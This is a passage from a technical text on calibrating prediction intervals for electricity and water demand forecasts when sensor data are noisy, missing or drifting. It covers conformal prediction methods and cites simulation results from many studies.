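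One way to produce a prediction interval is to train the forecaster to output quantiles. Its 95th-percentile output is a value that demand should exceed only 5% of the time, and the range between its 5th- and 95th-percentile outputs is a 90% interval.

Training usually minimises the pinball loss. For a quantile level q, an output Q and an outcome y, the loss is

q(y − Q) if y is above Q, and (1 − q)(Q − y) if y is below Q.

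At q = 0.95, the pinball loss is 95 when the outcome is 100 MW above the forecast and 5 when it is 100 MW below. The average loss is lowest when 5% of outcomes lie above the forecast. For the same reason, a utility should plan for the u / (u + s) quantile when each megawatt of shortfall costs u and each megawatt of surplus costs s.

Pretrained forecasters already output quantiles. Chronos-2 gives quantiles from 1% to 99%, according to Kaljevic and colleagues, while Moirai 2.0 and TimesFM 2.5 go only from 10% to 90%, so the widest interval they give directly is 80%. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five pretrained forecasters and found that their uncertainty estimates were consistently better than those of two baseline models, with no general tendency to be too narrow or too wide.

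A quantile output reflects how widely outcomes varied in the training data when the inputs looked similar. It therefore allows for the sensor noise in that data, but not for a fault that starts later.

### Split conformal calibration

The alternative is to take the width from errors that the forecaster has actually made. Split conformal calibration does this with data that played no part in training. To make a 90% interval, a utility would:

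1. Train the forecaster on one part of the record.
2. Use it to forecast n outcomes in another part, the calibration data, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest and pick the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. Give every new forecast the interval from q below it to q above it.

With 99 calibration errors, q is the 90th smallest. The method assumes that the 99 old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. The new error then has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and therefore no larger than q, so the interval contains the new outcome at least 90% of the time. This holds for any error distribution and any forecaster, though a poor forecaster gets wide intervals.

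Conformalised quantile regression uses the same steps to correct quantile outputs. The error in step 2 is instead the distance from the outcome to the nearest limit of the model's own interval, negative if the outcome falls inside. Both limits then move outwards by q, or inwards if q is negative.

The coverage guarantee holds only on average over all forecasts, so coverage can be poor for weeks at a time. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (Cho and Matteson, 2026) examined the 80% intervals that three pretrained models gave for daily bike rentals. Errors were largest in summer, when demand peaked. In some stretches of 100 forecasts, fewer than 60% of outcomes fell inside the intervals.

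Utility data are never quite exchangeable, because errors persist from hour to hour and change with the seasons. In ordinary conditions this reduces coverage only modestly. In the simulations in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), split conformal intervals covered close to 90% of outcomes for a stationary series and about 84% in a harder case. *pyconformal* (2026), which describes a software library for such intervals, reports coverage between 88.4% and 89.6% on three real series. A sensor fault that begins after calibration does more damage because the new errors come from a different distribution.

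### How timing changes the result

Suppose a forecaster's errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With plenty of calibration data, q is 1.645 and the interval covers 90% of outcomes.

A 90% prediction interval calibrated on normal forecast errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 extends 1.645 either side of the forecast. If an input sensor then becomes noisy and adds 0.5 to the error variance, the standard deviation rises to 1.22 and coverage falls to about 82%, because the interval does not widen. If the sensor instead develops an offset that lowers every forecast by 1, coverage falls to about 74%, and nearly all the misses are on one side. Demand exceeds the upper limit in 26% of hours, against the intended 5%, and drops below the lower limit in only 0.4%. Counting the misses on each side separately can therefore distinguish an offset from noise.

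Noise in the calibration outcomes has the opposite effect. If the demand meter is noisy and the inputs are clean, each recorded error combines the forecaster's error with the meter's. Meter noise with variance 0.5 raises q to about 2.01, and the interval then covers the true value about 96% of the time.

| Corruption | Interval | Coverage of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| None | ±1.645 | 90% |
| Input noise that starts after calibration | ±1.645 | 82% |
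| Input noise during calibration and afterwards | ±2.01 | 90% |
| Input noise that ends after calibration | ±2.01 | 96% |
| Input offset that starts after calibration | ±1.645 | 74% |
| Noise in the calibration outcomes | ±2.01 | 96% |

Intervals that are too wide also cost money. If the standard deviation is 300 MW, the upper limit is 493 MW above the forecast with a clean meter and 604 MW with the noisy one. A utility that buys reserves up to the higher limit holds 111 MW it does not need.

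*Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves that conformalised quantile regression still covers the true value at least as often as promised when the noise is symmetric and independent, the outcomes have a symmetric distribution with a single peak, and the model's limits lie on either side of the median. The paper also reports a simulation in which a forecaster trained and calibrated on 10,000 outcomes with added noise was tested on 5,000 clean ones. Its intervals covered the clean outcomes more often than promised when the noise was symmetric, even with very heavy tails, and when it was lopsided but averaged zero.

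The prediction intervals covered too few outcomes in two cases. In one, the noise was always positive. In the other, the corruption moved each outcome towards the average by a random amount, up to half the distance, which made the errors look smaller than they were. A utility can cause a similar problem by accident if it fills gaps in its demand record with averages and then calibrates its intervals on the filled hours.

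### Coverage of the reading and coverage of the truth

A utility measures coverage by checking its prediction intervals against meter readings, so the measured coverage applies to the readings, not the true quantity. Coverage of the two can differ widely when the target meter has drifted.

Suppose the demand meter reads 1 unit too high and the forecaster has learned that offset from the drifted record. Calibration still gives an interval of ±1.645 around the forecast, and the utility finds that 90% of readings fall inside it, but only 74% of the true values do.

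The same happens without retraining if the forecaster adds the whole offset to its forecast, as forecasters with instance normalisation do, because the forecast and the reading then rise together.

| Forecaster | Coverage of the readings | Coverage of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the drifted record | 90% | 74% |
| Trained on clean data, passes on the whole offset | 90% | 74% |
| Trained on clean data, passes on 80% of it | 89% | 79% |
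| Trained on clean data, uses only weather and calendar | 74% | 90% |

Measured coverage looks acceptable in the first three rows even though the interval is wrong, and looks poor in the last row even though the interval is right. A utility would need about 8,000 independent hourly outcomes, nearly a year of data, to distinguish the third row's 89% from 90% with reasonable confidence. An offset of a full standard deviation is large, but an offset half that size still lowers coverage of the true value to 86% in the first two rows.

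Einbinder and colleagues also found that the effect of noise depended on whether it was in the training data. Noise that was always positive lowered coverage of the true value when it was in both the training and the calibration outcomes, but coverage stayed at or above the target when they corrupted only the calibration data.

More noise in the readings also lowers measured coverage, though not always by the same amount as true coverage. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Capability Tracking* (2026) simulates telemetry from organisations and increases the noise in the readings partway through. After the increase, nominal 90% intervals contained the hidden true state 82.9% of the time and the readings 75.4% of the time. Adaptive conformal inference (covered in a later section), which adjusts interval width as outcomes arrive, raised coverage of the readings to 84.1%. But it targets the next reading,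 so it cannot correct a meter that is measuring the wrong thing.

A real change in demand also lowers measured coverage. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) tests LightGBM on a data centre's load, which rose in mid-May. About 61% of the training data came from before the rise, and the nominal 90% intervals covered 82.4%, 73.9% and 63.4% of outcomes on three forecasting tasks. This kind of concept drift may therefore be easier to detect from coverage than a drifting meter, although the meter is the one that could be repaired.

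Correcting the readings before calibration helps only as far as the correction is accurate. In *Neural Conjugate Aggregation* (2026), a method for combining several biased sensors, intervals calibrated to bias-corrected readings had too little coverage on some datasets.

### Predicted covariates that the model takes as exact

If a load model receives tomorrow's temperature as a single predicted path, its interval leaves out the chance that the path is wrong.

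Suppose a load model's errors have a standard deviation of 150 MW when given the exact temperature, and each degree changes load by 100 MW. If the temperature forecast has errors with a standard deviation of 2 °C, it adds 200 MW of error. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, their combined standard deviation is 250 MW. An 80% interval calculated for exact temperatures is ±192 MW, but it covers only about 56% of outcomes when the model uses forecast temperatures.

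Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, tested five pretrained forecasters on predicting electricity load from temperature and turbine output from wind speed. They first had each model forecast the covariate (temperature or wind speed) and the target together from their past values. They then gave the model its own median forecast of the covariate as if it were known, and had it forecast the target again. This added no new information, so an ideal forecaster would have produced the same prediction interval for the target both times.

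In a third version, they drew 100 possible covariate paths from the model's first forecast, made a separate target forecast for each, and merged the results into one distribution. The table shows the coverage of nominal 80% intervals for three of the five models.

| Data | Forecaster | Direct forecast | One predicted path | 100 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Chronos-2 | 69.4% | 46.2% | 65.7% |
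| | TimesFM-3 | 71.2% | 53.2% | 66.5% |
| | TiRex-2 | 71.4% | 60.9% | 66.0% |
| Wind power | Chronos-2 | 71.9% | 46.1% | 65.2% |
| | TimesFM-3 | 71.8% | 25.5% | 72.5% |
| | TiRex-2 | 84.1% | 30.5% | 79.8% |

The wind results would mislead a utility that checked only point errors. With one predicted path, TiRex-2's mean absolute error fell from 212 to 205, but its average interval width shrank from 620 to 71. The other four models also had smaller point errors and narrower intervals.

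Using 100 paths, much as ISO New England's prototype does with weather errors, recovered a median of about 77% of the lost coverage across all five models and a third dataset of shop sales. Even the direct load forecasts covered only about 70% of outcomes. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 covered about 80% when given the actual temperatures.

Widening the intervals according to past errors removed much of the remaining error in coverage. Choi and colleagues held back the most recent block of each history, measured how far its outcomes fell outside the model's interval, and moved the limits outwards by the 80th percentile of those distances. For Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2 on the three datasets, the average distance from 80% coverage fell from 8.4 points to 3.4. The correction was estimated from very few past forecasts and is not guaranteed to hold if the reliability of the covariates changes.

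One simulation tested the effect of replacing a covariate with an unrelated series. The original covariate and the target followed the same hidden process, so the covariate's future values were useful for forecasting. The replacement had the same variance and persistence as the original.

| Covariate given to Chronos-2 | Mean absolute error | Coverage of 80% interval | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
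| Unrelated in both past and future | 0.80 | 79% | 2.52 |
| Useful in the past, unrelated in the future | 1.26 | 45% | 1.88 |

The future values were identical in the two rows. When the history showed the covariate to be unhelpful, the forecast was as good as one made without it, and the interval was about right. When the history made the covariate look reliable, the model followed it and narrowed the interval. Two statistical models fitted to the same histories did about as badly, with coverage of 45% and 48%, so the failure is not specific to neural networks. CITRAS-FM, another pretrained model, lost only about 4 points of coverage, but it also gained the least from a good covariate.

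A milder fault also lowered coverage. When the future covariate was mixed with the unrelated series so that its correlation with the original was 0.75, Chronos-2's coverage was 16 percentage points lower after a clean history than after an equally degraded one.

A utility creates the harmful combination when it supplies measured temperatures for the past and forecast temperatures for the future. Supplying the original weather forecasts for the past alongside the measurements, as in the Munich heating test, should reduce this risk.

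### Lower risk through higher forecasts

An upper limit can also look safer because the whole forecast has moved up. Hong and Lee call this "fake safety". They started with four networks trained to minimise squared error on California load and weather data. They then trained them further with the pinball loss at the 2.5%, 50% and 97.5% levels, giving the two outer levels four times the weight of the middle one. They call this step probabilistic calibration, but it does not use conformal calibration.

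They measured the reserve each network would need, defined as the 99.5th percentile of its shortfalls as a share of the forecast. They also measured each network's forecast bias, the average amount by which the middle forecast for 24 hours ahead exceeded actual load.

| Network | Bias before | Bias after | Reserve before | Reserve after | MAPE before | MAPE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Mamba | 244 MW | 405 MW | 16.3% | 13.7% | 4.42% | 3.63% |
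| PowerMamba | 371 MW | 480 MW | 12.9% | 13.7% | 3.95% | 4.19% |
| Mamba-ProbTSF | 177 MW | 355 MW | 14.9% | 14.2% | 4.26% | 3.69% |
| iTransformer | 109 MW | 1,862 MW | 28.7% | 13.8% | 9.34% | 10.08% |

The iTransformer, which applies attention across variables, halved its reserve, but its average forecast rose by more than 1,700 MW and its forecasts exceeded actual load in 79% of hours. A utility using it would schedule that surplus every hour to avoid a few large shortfalls. The average forecasts of the other three networks rose by only 110 to 180 MW, and two of these networks became more accurate. The pinball loss is lowest at the correct quantiles and does not in itself reward raising the middle forecast. The iTransformer's error was already more than twice that of the others, which suggests that the network was poorly fitted as well as a problem with the objective.

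Hong and Lee then added a penalty for forecasts that were too high on average or too often. It cut the iTransformer's bias to 456 MW and its MAPE to 5.04%, while the reserve rose only to 15.2%. The same penalty failed on PowerMamba, where bias rose to 2,027 MW and 94% of forecasts were too high, yet the reserve fell to 7.4%, the best figure in the experiment. Reserve requirements are therefore misleading unless the utility also reports bias.

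The experiment included no sensor faults, and a bias check cannot reveal inflation that comes from a demand meter reading high.

### Direct tests of coverage under faults

Few published tests measure interval coverage when a utility's sensor data are corrupted. Kaljevic and colleagues reported only point errors, although all four pretrained models in their benchmark can output quantiles. SensorFault-Bench ranks forecasters by squared error.

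Its results do allow a rough estimate of coverage. If a fault multiplies the squared error by D and the errors stay normally distributed, the coverage of a 90% interval calibrated on clean data equals the probability that a standard normal variable falls within ±1.645/√D. The GRU's degradation ratio of 1.06 on the turbine and transformer data would lower coverage to about 89%. Chronos-2's ratio of 1.45 on the transformer data would lower it to 83%, and its ratio of 1.91 on the traffic data to 77%. Each ratio averages mild and severe faults, so coverage during a severe fault would be lower.

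Researchers have tested the effects of missing data more directly. In *Predictive Uncertainty in Short-Term PV Forecasting under Missing Data*, Pashmchi, Benoit and Kanagawa (2026) used a year of hourly solar output from industrial sites in Čačak, Serbia. They removed several whole weeks of power readings, about 29.5% of the total, from the training and test data but kept the irradiance readings. Four forecasting methods predicted the next hour's output from the previous 24 hours.

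The researchers filled the gaps in two ways. Single imputation replaced each missing reading with the average output from hours with similar irradiance. Multiple imputation drew one of those outputs at random, and repeated this to make five complete versions of the data, each with its own forecaster. The final forecast was the average of the five, with variance

average variance of the five forecasts + 1.2 × variance between the five forecasts.

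The second term is the uncertainty about the missing readings, which single imputation leaves out. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

| Method | Random forest | Nearest neighbours | Neural network | Lasso (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single imputation | 74.4% | 83.8% | 83.0% | 85.1% |
| Multiple imputation of forecast inputs only | 84.1% | 88.5% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Multiple imputation of training data and inputs | 85.2% | 92.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% |

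Most of the gain came from the gaps in the forecast inputs. The typical point error stayed between 12% and 14% of peak output, so comparing point errors would not have shown the difference.

The study has no result for complete data, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall in coverage the gaps caused. Part of it probably came from the interval method, which set the width from errors on the training data. A random forest fits its training data very closely, which makes those errors too small, and the random forest had the lowest coverage throughout. Split conformal calibration avoids this problem by using errors on data held out from training.

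Prediction intervals can have acceptable average coverage and still fail during real sensor outages. In *When Sensors Fail*, Huang and Chang (2026) built 90% split conformal intervals around a GRU's forecasts on public traffic and air-quality records. They separately examined forecasts issued when a sensor had missed more than 12 consecutive readings.

| Record | Coverage, all forecasts | Coverage after a long gap |
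|---|---|---|
| Traffic, METR-LA | 89.3% | 86.4% |
| Air quality, AQI-36 | 91.8% | 57.5% |
| Air quality, AQI-437 | 91.9% | 79.3% |

Overall coverage changes little if long gaps are rare. For example, if 3% of forecasts follow a long gap and have 57.5% coverage, and the rest have 91%, overall coverage is still 90%. The two air-quality records share stations, so they are not independent evidence.

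Long gaps also remove the outcomes needed to check forecasts. In the traffic record, the sensors came back in time to score only 123,099 of the 1,618,824 forecasts issued after a long gap, or 7.6%. The 86.4% coverage applies only to those scored forecasts. Coverage across all forecasts issued after a long gap could be anywhere from about 7%, if every unscored forecast missed, to about 99%, if none did. A stricter statistical test, which allows for any dependence between sensors and between hours, was inconclusive in 26 of 30 checks, and the other four had no outcomes to score.

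A water utility has the same difficulty when its flow logger fails for a day, because the logger would also have recorded the actual flows that the forecasts predicted. A second meter on the same main, or a calculation from pump flows and tank levels, could supply some of those values.

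## Calibrating intervals when the data are known to be noisy

Noise in past outcomes usually makes prediction intervals too wide. In the earlier example, where the forecaster's errors have variance 1 and the demand meter's noise has variance 0.5, ordinary conformal calibration gives a 90% interval of ±2.01, although ±1.645 would be enough. A utility can accept the extra width, or narrow the intervals if it knows how noisy its readings are.

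### Leaving noisy outcomes uncorrected

Einbinder and colleagues argue that most users can safely calibrate on noisy outcomes. In addition to their result for quantile forecasters, they prove that an interval centred on a point forecast keeps its coverage under two conditions. The forecast must equal the average reading for the given inputs, and the noise must leave that average unchanged while making errors beyond any given size at least as likely as they would be without it. Independent, symmetric meter noise normally meets the second condition, but drift does not because it moves the average.

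One test used photographs, with the mean score from about 200 raters as the truth and the mean from ten of them as the noisy outcome. Intervals calibrated on the ten-rater scores were wider than necessary and covered the truth more often than intended. Coverage is not guaranteed without further conditions, because for any kind of noise, some way of scoring the errors gives less coverage than it would with clean data.

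Some meters are right most of the time and badly wrong in a few hours. Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, assume that a share ε of the calibration errors comes from a different distribution. Let F₁(q) be the share of clean errors no larger than the threshold q, and F₂(q) the same share for the faulty errors. For a target miss rate α, they show that

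coverage of clean outcomes ≈ 1 − α + ε(F₁(q) − F₂(q)),

accurate to within 1/(n + 1) for n calibration errors, after averaging over calibration samples. The difference between the two shares cannot exceed 1, so contamination never lowers coverage by more than ε. If 5% of the hours are faulty, calibrating for 95% guarantees at least 90%.

The direction of the effect depends on the size of the faulty errors. The table shows the two extremes for a 90% interval. Errors are very large if the meter records nonsense and zero if a data-cleaning program fills gaps with the forecast itself.

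| Share of faulty hours | Coverage if faulty errors are huge | Coverage if faulty errors are zero |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.7% | 89.5% |
| 10% | about 100% | 88.9% |
| 20% | about 100% | 87.5% |

Once more than 10% of the errors are huge, the threshold falls among them and the interval becomes too wide to be useful. Clarkson and colleagues saw the same change of direction in a simulated regression with 1,000 calibration points. Coverage was too high when the contaminating errors had a larger standard deviation than the clean ones, and too low when it was smaller.

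Their model assumes that faults occur independently each hour, but a frozen meter corrupts many hours in a row. The simplest remedy for both extremes is to leave flagged and filled-in hours out of the calibration data. This works as long as the remaining hours are typical, which is doubtful if meters tend to fail in storms.

### Subtracting the meter's noise

When every reading is slightly noisy, there are no bad hours to remove. If the utility knows the variance of the noise, it can correct the interval in three steps:

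1. Measure the variance of the forecast errors against the meter readings, which is 1.5 in the example.
2. Subtract the variance of the meter's noise, leaving 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0.
3. Multiply the square root of the result by 1.645 for a 90% interval, which gives ±1.645.

A utility that already has a conformal threshold can instead multiply it by √(1.0/1.5), or about 0.82, which narrows the interval from ±2.01 to ±1.645. Both versions assume that the errors are normally distributed and that the noise has zero mean and constant variance and is unrelated to the forecaster's error.

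Overestimating the noise makes the interval too narrow. The table keeps the true noise variance at 0.5 and changes only the value the utility subtracts.

| Noise variance subtracted | Interval | Coverage of true demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±2.01 | 96% |
| 0.3 | ±1.80 | 93% |
| 0.5 | ±1.645 | 90% |
| 0.7 | ±1.47 | 86% |
| 1.0 | ±1.16 | 76% |

The correction is most sensitive to a wrong noise estimate when the noise is larger than the forecaster's own error, which is also when the correction would help most. If the forecaster's error variance is 0.1 and the noise variance is 0.5, subtracting 0.55 instead of 0.5 halves the remaining variance and cuts coverage to 76%. A cautious utility would use a noise variance from the low end of the plausible range.

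Noise that lasts for hours causes a worse failure. Suppose the meter's error is the same in the input history as in the outcome, and the forecaster passes it on in full. The meter error then cancels when the forecast is compared with the reading, so the measured error variance is only 1.0, while the variance against true demand is 1.5. The utility should add the noise variance of 0.5. If it subtracts 0.5 instead, the interval is ±1.16 and covers true demand about 66% of the time.

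A meter's data sheet seldom gives the random part of its error separately, but it can be estimated directly from two meters on the same line. If their errors are independent, the variance of the difference between their readings is the sum of their noise variances. A constant offset in either meter does not affect that variance.

In *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models Under Label Noise*, Cohen, Goldberger and Tirer (2025) developed a version that does not require normal forecast errors. It still requires the distribution of the noise and assumes that the noise is unrelated to the inputs once the true value is given. The algorithm starts from the ordinary threshold, which makes the intervals too wide, and lowers it in small steps. At each step it estimates the coverage of the true outcomes by deconvolution, which infers the clean distribution from the noisy one. It stops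 just before the estimate falls below 90%.

Tests of the algorithm used networks that estimate a patient's age from a medical image. The noise added to the ages was normally distributed, with a standard deviation one-fifth that of the ages. Interval lengths are in standard deviations of age.

| Calibration | Chest X-rays: coverage | Length | Hand scans: coverage | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean outcomes | 90.0% | 0.58 | 90.1% | 0.66 |
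| Noisy outcomes, no correction | 96.1% | 0.95 | 94.1% | 0.94 |
| Corrected, noise assumed 25% too small | 91.5% | 0.71 | 90.8% | 0.79 |
| Corrected, right noise level | 90.6% | 0.67 | 90.1% | 0.74 |
| Corrected, noise assumed 25% too large | 88.5% | 0.60 | 89.7% | 0.60 |

Cohen and colleagues also estimated the noise from the data. Their network predicts its own error variance for each image, and they averaged the lowest 1% of these values, reasoning that the error in the easiest cases is almost all noise. This gave 0.205 when the true standard deviation was 0.2 and 0.314 when it was 0.3. Demand forecasting probably has no such cases, since some demand is unpredictable even on the quietest night. The noise estimate would then include real forecast error, making the interval too narrow.

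Calibrating on substitutes for the true values is less reliable than calibrating on the true values themselves. *Neural Conjugate Aggregation* compares several substitutes in networks of biased sensors. Values drawn from the spread of the sensors' readings gave intervals that were consistently too wide. Values drawn from the model's own predicted distribution gave the narrowest intervals, but these contained the true value less often than intended when the errors had heavy tails.

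### Calibrating on the inputs the forecaster will really get

Noise in the forecaster's inputs makes the forecast worse, so the interval should be wider. The direct method is to calibrate under operating conditions. The utility takes a held-out stretch of its archive, adds the noise, gaps and delays it expects in use, reruns the forecaster and measures the errors against the best available record of actual outcomes. If the simulated faults match the real ones in kind and frequency, the usual coverage guarantee holds on average over all forecasts.

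Intervals can reach their target coverage on average and still cover too few of the hours with poor inputs. For example, if forecast errors are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in the 90% of hours with good inputs and 2 in the other 10%, a single interval of ±1.81 covers 90% of all hours but only 63% of those with poor inputs, compared with 93% of the rest. Separate intervals of ±1.645 for good inputs and ±3.29 for poor inputs cover 90% of each group, with the same average width.

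Mondrian conformal prediction calculates a separate threshold for each group of forecasts. It needs only a rule that assigns every forecast to a group before the outcome is known, such as one based on a data-quality flag or the age of the newest reading. The utility sorts its past errors by group and calculates a threshold from each group's errors. The coverage guarantee then holds within each group, provided that old and new errors in the group are exchangeable.

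Calibrating each group separately requires more data. A 90% interval needs at least 9 errors in each group, or 19 if the utility calibrates the upper and lower limits individually at 5% each. Thresholds based on so few errors are very unstable. With 30 independent errors, a threshold's actual coverage has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points around 90%. The standard deviation falls to 3 points with 99 errors and 1 point with 1,000. A flag that appears in 1% of hours gives about 88 errors a year, and these are far from independent if they come from a handful of outages.

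*Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting* (2026) groups solar forecasts by hour of day and wind forecasts by the size of their predicted uncertainty. Any group with fewer than 30 errors gets the threshold computed from all data combined. This is reasonable for a rare hour of sunlight but dangerous for a rare fault, because in the example above, hours with poor inputs would get the ±1.81 threshold and 63% coverage.

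Another option is to merge similar groups. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026), a paper on classifiers with several data sources, suggests merging groups that differ in only a few missing sources. The coverage guarantee then applies to the merged group but not to each group within it. A utility with too few recorded forecast errors for one fault could use the threshold from a more severe fault, which would probably make the intervals wider than necessary.

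### Calibrating for each pattern of missing inputs

Missing inputs create many more groups than flags do. Ten inputs have 1,024 possible patterns of available and missing values, and most never occur in the calibration data. *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2023) solved this by creating the missing patterns artificially, although its tests did not use utility data.

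Filling gaps in the data and then calibrating as usual provably gives the promised average coverage, whatever the reason for the gaps, as long as the filling method treats all data points alike. Coverage can still be poor for particular patterns of missing values, because the right interval width depends on what is missing. For example, if a load forecast has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 150 MW when a temperature reading is available, and losing that reading adds an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 200 MW, the 90% interval should widen from ±247 MW to ±411 MW.

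Their "exact" method produces a threshold for the current pattern:

1. Note which inputs are missing now.
2. In the calibration data, keep only the cases in which no other input was missing.
3. Delete the currently missing inputs from those cases and fill the gaps in the same way as in live use.
4. Rerun the forecaster on them and calculate the threshold from the resulting errors.

This guarantees 90% coverage for every pattern of missing readings if the data are exchangeable, readings go missing completely at random, and the pattern carries no information about the outcome beyond what the complete inputs would have shown.

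Step 2 can discard most of the calibration data. In one of their simulations, each of ten inputs was missing 20% of the time. When all ten were available for the current forecast, only 27 of the 250 calibration cases (about 11%) were complete. A utility with ten feeds, each missing 1% of the time, would keep about 90% of its cases.

The "nested" method keeps every calibration case. For each one, it hides any input missing from either that case or the current one from both, then calculates the case's contribution. The final interval comes from the quantiles of all these contributions. It tends to be too wide, and its guarantee requires the further assumption that uncertainty never falls when more inputs are missing. In the simulations with 20% of values missing, the exact method's intervals were close to the ideal width and the nested method's were wider. With 40% missing, the nested method's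 intervals were narrower and more stable, because the exact method had so few calibration cases left.

On real data with artificial gaps, including a bike-rental dataset, ordinary calibration reached 90% coverage on average but fell far below it for the worst pattern of gaps, while both new methods reached 90% for every pattern. On hospital records of 28,855 trauma patients, where the gaps occurred naturally, both new methods brought coverage closer to 90% for each common pattern.

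Utility readings often do not go missing at random, since a storm can cut a wind farm's data link and change its output at the same time. Fan, Park and colleagues (2025) allow for this in *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*. They fill each gap in the calibration data with a random draw from a model of the missing value, then delete from every case the inputs that the current forecast lacks. This makes every calibration case usable, but the filled-in cases differ in distribution from the live data, so the method weights each case by how likely it is under the live distribution relative to the filled-in one.

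With exact weights, coverage is at least 90% for every pattern, whatever causes the gaps. But the utility has to estimate the weights, and if storms are rare in its records, the estimates will be poor just when they matter. *Beyond Imputation* (2026) avoids artificial gaps and offers a guarantee for each pattern that occurs in the calibration data, but not for a combination of failures that has never happened before.

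### Weighting past errors by similarity

Many changes in data quality are gradual and do not fall into groups. Weighted calibration uses all past errors but gives the most relevant ones more weight. The utility assigns a weight to each past error and to the new forecast, whose error it treats as infinite. It then picks the smallest threshold for which errors at or below it hold at least 90% of the total weight.

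The simplest weighting scheme gives older errors less weight. If each hour's error counts 1% less than the next hour's, the threshold is about as stable as one from 199 equally weighted errors, however long the archive. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* points out that age is a poor guide when a heat wave resembles one from two years ago more closely than it does the weather two days ago. Errors can instead be weighted by how similar the conditions were, as *CoCopula* (2026) does for renewable energy using physical features of the operating conditions. A utility could add the number of missing inputs and the age of the newest reading to these features.

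Weighting past errors by similarity gives a weaker guarantee than grouping them. Coverage can fall below 90% by as much as the weighted average difference between the distribution of each past error and that of the new one. *Conformal Prediction for Time Series with Modern Hopfield Networks* (2023) explains that concentrating the weight on a few very similar hours reduces this loss but leaves fewer errors for estimating the threshold. Its method learns which past hours had similar errors.

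Sensor faults that are not flagged may show up in the forecast errors, even though they do not appear in the operating conditions. *Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction* (2024) compares the latest run of errors with every earlier run of the same length, and gives more weight to the errors that followed the closest matches. It also splits the 10% miss rate between the two sides of the interval so that the interval is as narrow as possible. If a sensor has started to push every forecast too low, recent errors all have the same sign, and the interval moves up. The method needs recent outcomes, which are not available for a day-ahead forecast.

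Jin and Lee (2026), in *Retrieval-Corrected Conformal Prediction for Time Series*, build an interval from the most similar past errors, with separate upper and lower limits. As a safeguard, they then multiply its width by a single factor calibrated on how well such intervals performed before.

Weighting can also help when a utility has a trusted reference instrument for part of its record and only cheap sensors afterwards. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (Choi, 2026) studied this for air-quality sensors. The method assumes that pollution and weather may change, but that a sensor's response to any given combination of them stays the same. It finds the distribution of pollution that best explains the new readings and weights the old calibration errors to match. For example, if a sensor reads twice the true value on average, a mean reading of 2 implies a mean pollution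 level of 1.

Drift breaks that assumption. If the same sensor develops an offset of +1, the method estimates a 0.5 rise in pollution that did not occur and recalibrates for it. On real air-quality data, intervals transferred from spring to autumn, or from one year to the next, had substantially lower coverage than intended. A utility using this method would therefore still need periodic checks against the reference instrument.

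### Wrong reports of hits and misses

Online methods adjust the interval as new data arrive instead of relying on a fixed set of calibration errors. Adaptive conformal inference, described in the next section, widens the interval after each reported miss and narrows it slightly after each reported hit, so that the reported miss rate settles at the target α. Misreported hits and misses therefore change the true miss rate.

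Let m be the true miss rate, and suppose each report is wrong with probability p, whether it is a hit or a miss. Reported misses consist of true misses reported correctly and hits reported as misses:

reported miss rate = m(1 − p) + (1 − m)p = p + m(1 − 2p)

The method keeps this rate at α, so

m = (α − p) / (1 − 2p)

The table shows the result for a target of 90%, with the widths for normally distributed errors of variance 1.

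| Wrong reports | True miss rate | Coverage | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 90% | ±1.645 |
| 2% | 8.3% | 91.7% | ±1.73 |
| 5% | 5.6% | 94.4% | ±1.91 |
| 8% | 2.4% | 97.6% | ±2.26 |
| 10% or more | 0% | 100% | Grows until it reaches a limit |

Coverage rises because hits are far more common than misses, so most wrong reports are hits reported as misses. Once the probability p of a wrong report reaches 10%, even an interval that contains every outcome has a reported miss rate of at least 10%, and no finite interval brings that rate down to the target.

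If data errors only hide misses, the interval becomes too narrow. Suppose a database fills in 20% of the outcomes with the forecast itself, so that they always count as hits. Only 80% of true misses are then recorded, so an interval calibrated to a 10% recorded miss rate settles at a true miss rate of 10%/0.8 = 12.5%. Its coverage is 87.5%, the same as in the earlier contamination table.

Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, prove that for any pattern of wrong reports, the true miss rate differs from α by at most the sum of three terms. The first is (B + η)/(ηT), where B is the largest possible error, η is the step size and T is the number of forecasts. It shrinks toward zero as T grows. The second is the difference between the numbers of false misses and false hits, divided by T. The third accounts for the threshold drifting beyond its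 useful range. In the 5% example, false misses make up 4.7% of forecasts and false hits 0.3%, and the difference explains the extra 4.4 points of coverage.

### Filtering and active compensation

Wang and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, filtering, rejects reports that cannot be true. If the threshold has reached B, the interval contains every possible outcome, so any reported miss must be false, and the method narrows the interval despite the report. If the threshold is below zero, the interval is empty, so any reported hit must be false. Between these limits the method accepts every report. Filtering removes the third term from the bound, which then counts only the wrong reports that arrive while the threshold is within the limits.

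Filtering stops the interval from growing without limit, but it barely changes the 94% coverage in the 5% example, where the threshold rarely reaches B. For a utility, B would be something like the largest conceivable demand error, and an interval that wide is useless for planning reserves.

The second remedy, active compensation, adds a correction for the reports within the limits. If the method knows p, it can replace each report, counted as 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, with

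(report − p) / (1 − 2p)

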